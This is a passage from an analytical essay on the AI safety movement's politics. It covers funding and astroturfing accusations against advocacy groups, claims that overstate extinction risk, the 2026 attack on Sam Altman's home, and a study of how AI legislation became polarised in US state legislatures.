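Humans First, another advocacy group, has faced a similar accusation. Instapundit's *Astroturf All the Way Down* (2026) quotes a Fox News investigation that found the group started with a loan from the Center for AI Safety and listed the Center's staff on its incorporation documents. Fox also objected that a self-described conservative movement had Green Party and socialist participants in its July protests. Their participation makes the label "conservative" misleading, but left-wing groups choosing to take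 part is not evidence that anyone faked the protests.

Anton Leicht predicted something close to this when he warned that critics would trace a safety movement back to a few donors. A sentence about funding on each group's home page would not prevent every attack, but opponents could no longer claim to have exposed a secret.

### Whether the warnings serve AI companies

Brockman and major investors in AI have put tens of millions of dollars into a campaign against the kind of rules that warnings about extinction encourage. They evidently think such rules would cost them more than the publicity is worth. This spending doesn't fit the suspicion, which ControlAI's staff hear from lawmakers, that companies give those warnings to attract investors.

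Super PACs that oppose the safety movement make the more specific charge that its warnings promote regulation favouring one company, Anthropic. Moskovitz and Tallinn, two of the movement's most influential donors, were early investors in Anthropic, so they could profit if the rules hurt its competitors more than they hurt Anthropic. Strict reporting requirements, for instance, may be easier to meet for a company that already has a large safety team.

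Anthropic answers that good governance requires more scrutiny of every AI company, including itself. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that helping AI companies is not why safety advocates raise the alarm. But he saw "a real risk" that many advocates are too close to the companies and too reluctant to propose measures that would badly hurt those companies.

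A group's demands are better evidence of whether it is working for Anthropic than its donors' investments are. A ban on superintelligence would restrict Anthropic too, so groups that demand one are unlikely to be working for the company. Public First Action is more open to the charge, because Anthropic supplies half its money and could influence it by threatening to stop. The group could show its independence by backing a rule that Anthropic opposes.

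The companies' own staff are also divided. Fearn (2026) reports in *OpenAI Employees Are Funding a Political Fight Against Their Own President* that seven OpenAI employees gave more than $215,000 to Guardrails Alliance, which supports candidates who want tighter rules for developers such as OpenAI. That is small compared with the money on Brockman's side, but it is hard to explain as marketing for OpenAI.

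Donors who hold shares in AI companies could publish the size of their holdings and leave decisions on policy grants to people without a stake. Campaign groups could limit how much of their budget comes from any AI company. These rules would reduce a donor's power over a group, though they would not prove that the group was impartial.

### Claims that go further than the evidence

Some outreach does not mention that experts disagree about the danger. John Sherman, the spokesperson for the Center for AI Safety, said that companies were building machines that were already beyond human control and had the "near-term potential to end all life on Earth". The Center had worded its extinction statement much more carefully.

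Irreplaceable goes further, saying that technology executives openly admit to building "a doomsday machine" and don't care as long as the money keeps coming. Several executives have signed a warning about extinction, but signing it was not an admission that they don't care. Inaccurate accusations like this one, and the misleading titles of some videos about AI, help anyone who wants to dismiss the warning itself.

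Campaigners can reply that even an unlikely disaster deserves a loud warning if it would kill everyone. They can also point to experts who have become more worried. In September 2026 leading researchers supported Jacob Coxon's warning (Semafor, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*, 2026). One was Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who had long believed that AI would advance fairly gradually and that people could make it safe. He now saw "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term".

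Christiano's change of mind deserves attention because he had been one of the field's more optimistic members, but it is still a judgement, and other experts disagree. The expert warnings support saying that extinction is possible and that some well-informed people consider it a near-term danger, but not that it is certain. Groups could ask an outside expert who doubts the danger to check their scripts for overstatement before release.

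### The attack on Sam Altman's home

On 10 April 2026 someone threw a Molotov cocktail at the San Francisco home of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Police arrested a 20-year-old man outside the company's headquarters, where he was allegedly trying to break in. Transformer reports that he had written online about existential risk. He had reportedly posted 34 messages in PauseAI's public chat forum over the previous couple of years, and an account in his name had posted about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, blamed incendiary rhetoric from "doomers".

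PauseAI said that it "unequivocally condemns this attack and all forms of violence, intimidation and harassment". Holly Elmore, who founded its American branch, told Fortune (2026) that before the attack she had expelled two activists who wanted to commit civil disobedience. They then founded another group, Stop AI. About five months before the attack on Altman's home, callers told police that one of the two had threatened to murder people at OpenAI's offices. PauseAI had enforced its rules by expelling him, but it could not control what he did afterwards.

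These incidents make it reasonable to worry that a few people who fear extinction will see violence as justified. But they don't show that campaigners' warnings caused the attack. Millions of people have heard similar warnings without attacking anyone, and we can't tell from the suspect's posts whether he would have acted differently if he hadn't read the warnings. Within 48 hours, police also arrested two other people for allegedly shooting at Altman's house, and they reportedly had no connection with the first suspect. Many of the people who praised the attack online seemed angry at rich executives in general.

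Transformer instead blames the field's insularity, arguing that it left frightened people without a broad coalition to join. If that is right, it is a reason for more outreach, but the claim is based on the same few incidents as Lehane's accusation.

Safety groups can lower the risk without settling who is right. They can keep condemning violence, report threats in their chat forums to the police, and give frightened people something lawful to do, as Siliconversations' video did by asking viewers to email their representatives.

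### Does outreach make AI a partisan issue?

Polarisation could affect every law on AI, a broader risk than violence by a few individuals. In *How New Issues Become Polarized*, Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff (2026) studied how polarisation begins in US state legislatures. They emailed a survey to 7,355 state legislators in December 2021 and received 129 responses, about 2%. Republicans made up 65% of the respondents but only 54% of all state legislators.

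Democrats and Republicans agreed more on the problem than on what the government should do about it. Most in both parties (76% of Democrats and 70% of Republicans) said AI's social and ethical risks were a major concern, rather than not too hard to address. But 67% of Democrats preferred formal government regulation, compared with 38% of Republicans. Republicans also ranked private companies much higher than Democrats did among the groups worth listening to. Both parties were about equally willing to consult academics on specific questions, such as AI's ethical effects.

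Jacobson and colleagues then traced how four state laws passed between 2019 and 2022:

| Law | What it covered | Vote |
|---|---|---|
| Idaho, 2019 | Public access to documents on AI used in bail decisions | Unanimous |
| Illinois, 2019 and 2021 | First notice and consent for AI-reviewed job interviews, then reports on applicants' race | Bipartisan at first, then some Republican opposition |
| Colorado, 2021 | Discrimination in insurance pricing | Party line |
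| Colorado, 2022 | Limits on facial recognition | More Republican support than the insurance law |

The two Colorado laws suggest that it matters who argues for a bill. Civil rights and consumer groups supported the insurance law, the insurance industry opposed it, and no academics testified. A year later, six academics supported the bill limiting facial recognition, and Republicans were more willing to vote for it. But the second bill covered a different subject and only two witnesses opposed it, so we can't tell how much the academics contributed.

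Idaho's original bill would have required developers to show that their tools were free from bias. Some legislators disputed that racial bias was a problem, so the bill's supporters avoided a partisan fight by dropping this requirement and asking only for transparency. This allowed the bill to pass unanimously, but the law offers weaker protection from discrimination than the original bill would have.

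Merve Hickok, president of the Center for AI and Digital Policy, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that funding for the opposing camps has polarised the field. In her view, policymakers now treat AI safety as something either to embrace or to resist, which weakens policy just as AI's effects on civil rights need more attention. The experiments by Hoes and Gilardi don't settle whether she is right, because they tested the public and her concern is what legislators do.

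The evidence for her view is limited. Jacobson and colleagues studied a period before ChatGPT and before either super PAC network existed, and none of the four laws they examined dealt with extinction. They did find that AI became more divisive as lobbying grew more coordinated, but legislators were also considering stricter rules by then. The new money doesn't split neatly along party lines either. Leading the Future supports candidates from both parties, and Guardrails Alliance spent more than $1 million opposing a Democrat and another $1 million opposing a Republican. Rival funding may be dividing politicians more by their stance toward the AI industry than by party.

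Safety groups could make a partisan split less likely by sending academics and experts from both parties to testify, and by briefing Republican and Democratic offices equally. That would not address Hickok's concern, because the Idaho bill won support from both parties only after its sponsors dropped the protection against bias. Donors who take her argument seriously could also give civil rights groups unrestricted grants, so they can afford to oppose a compromise that doesn't address discrimination.
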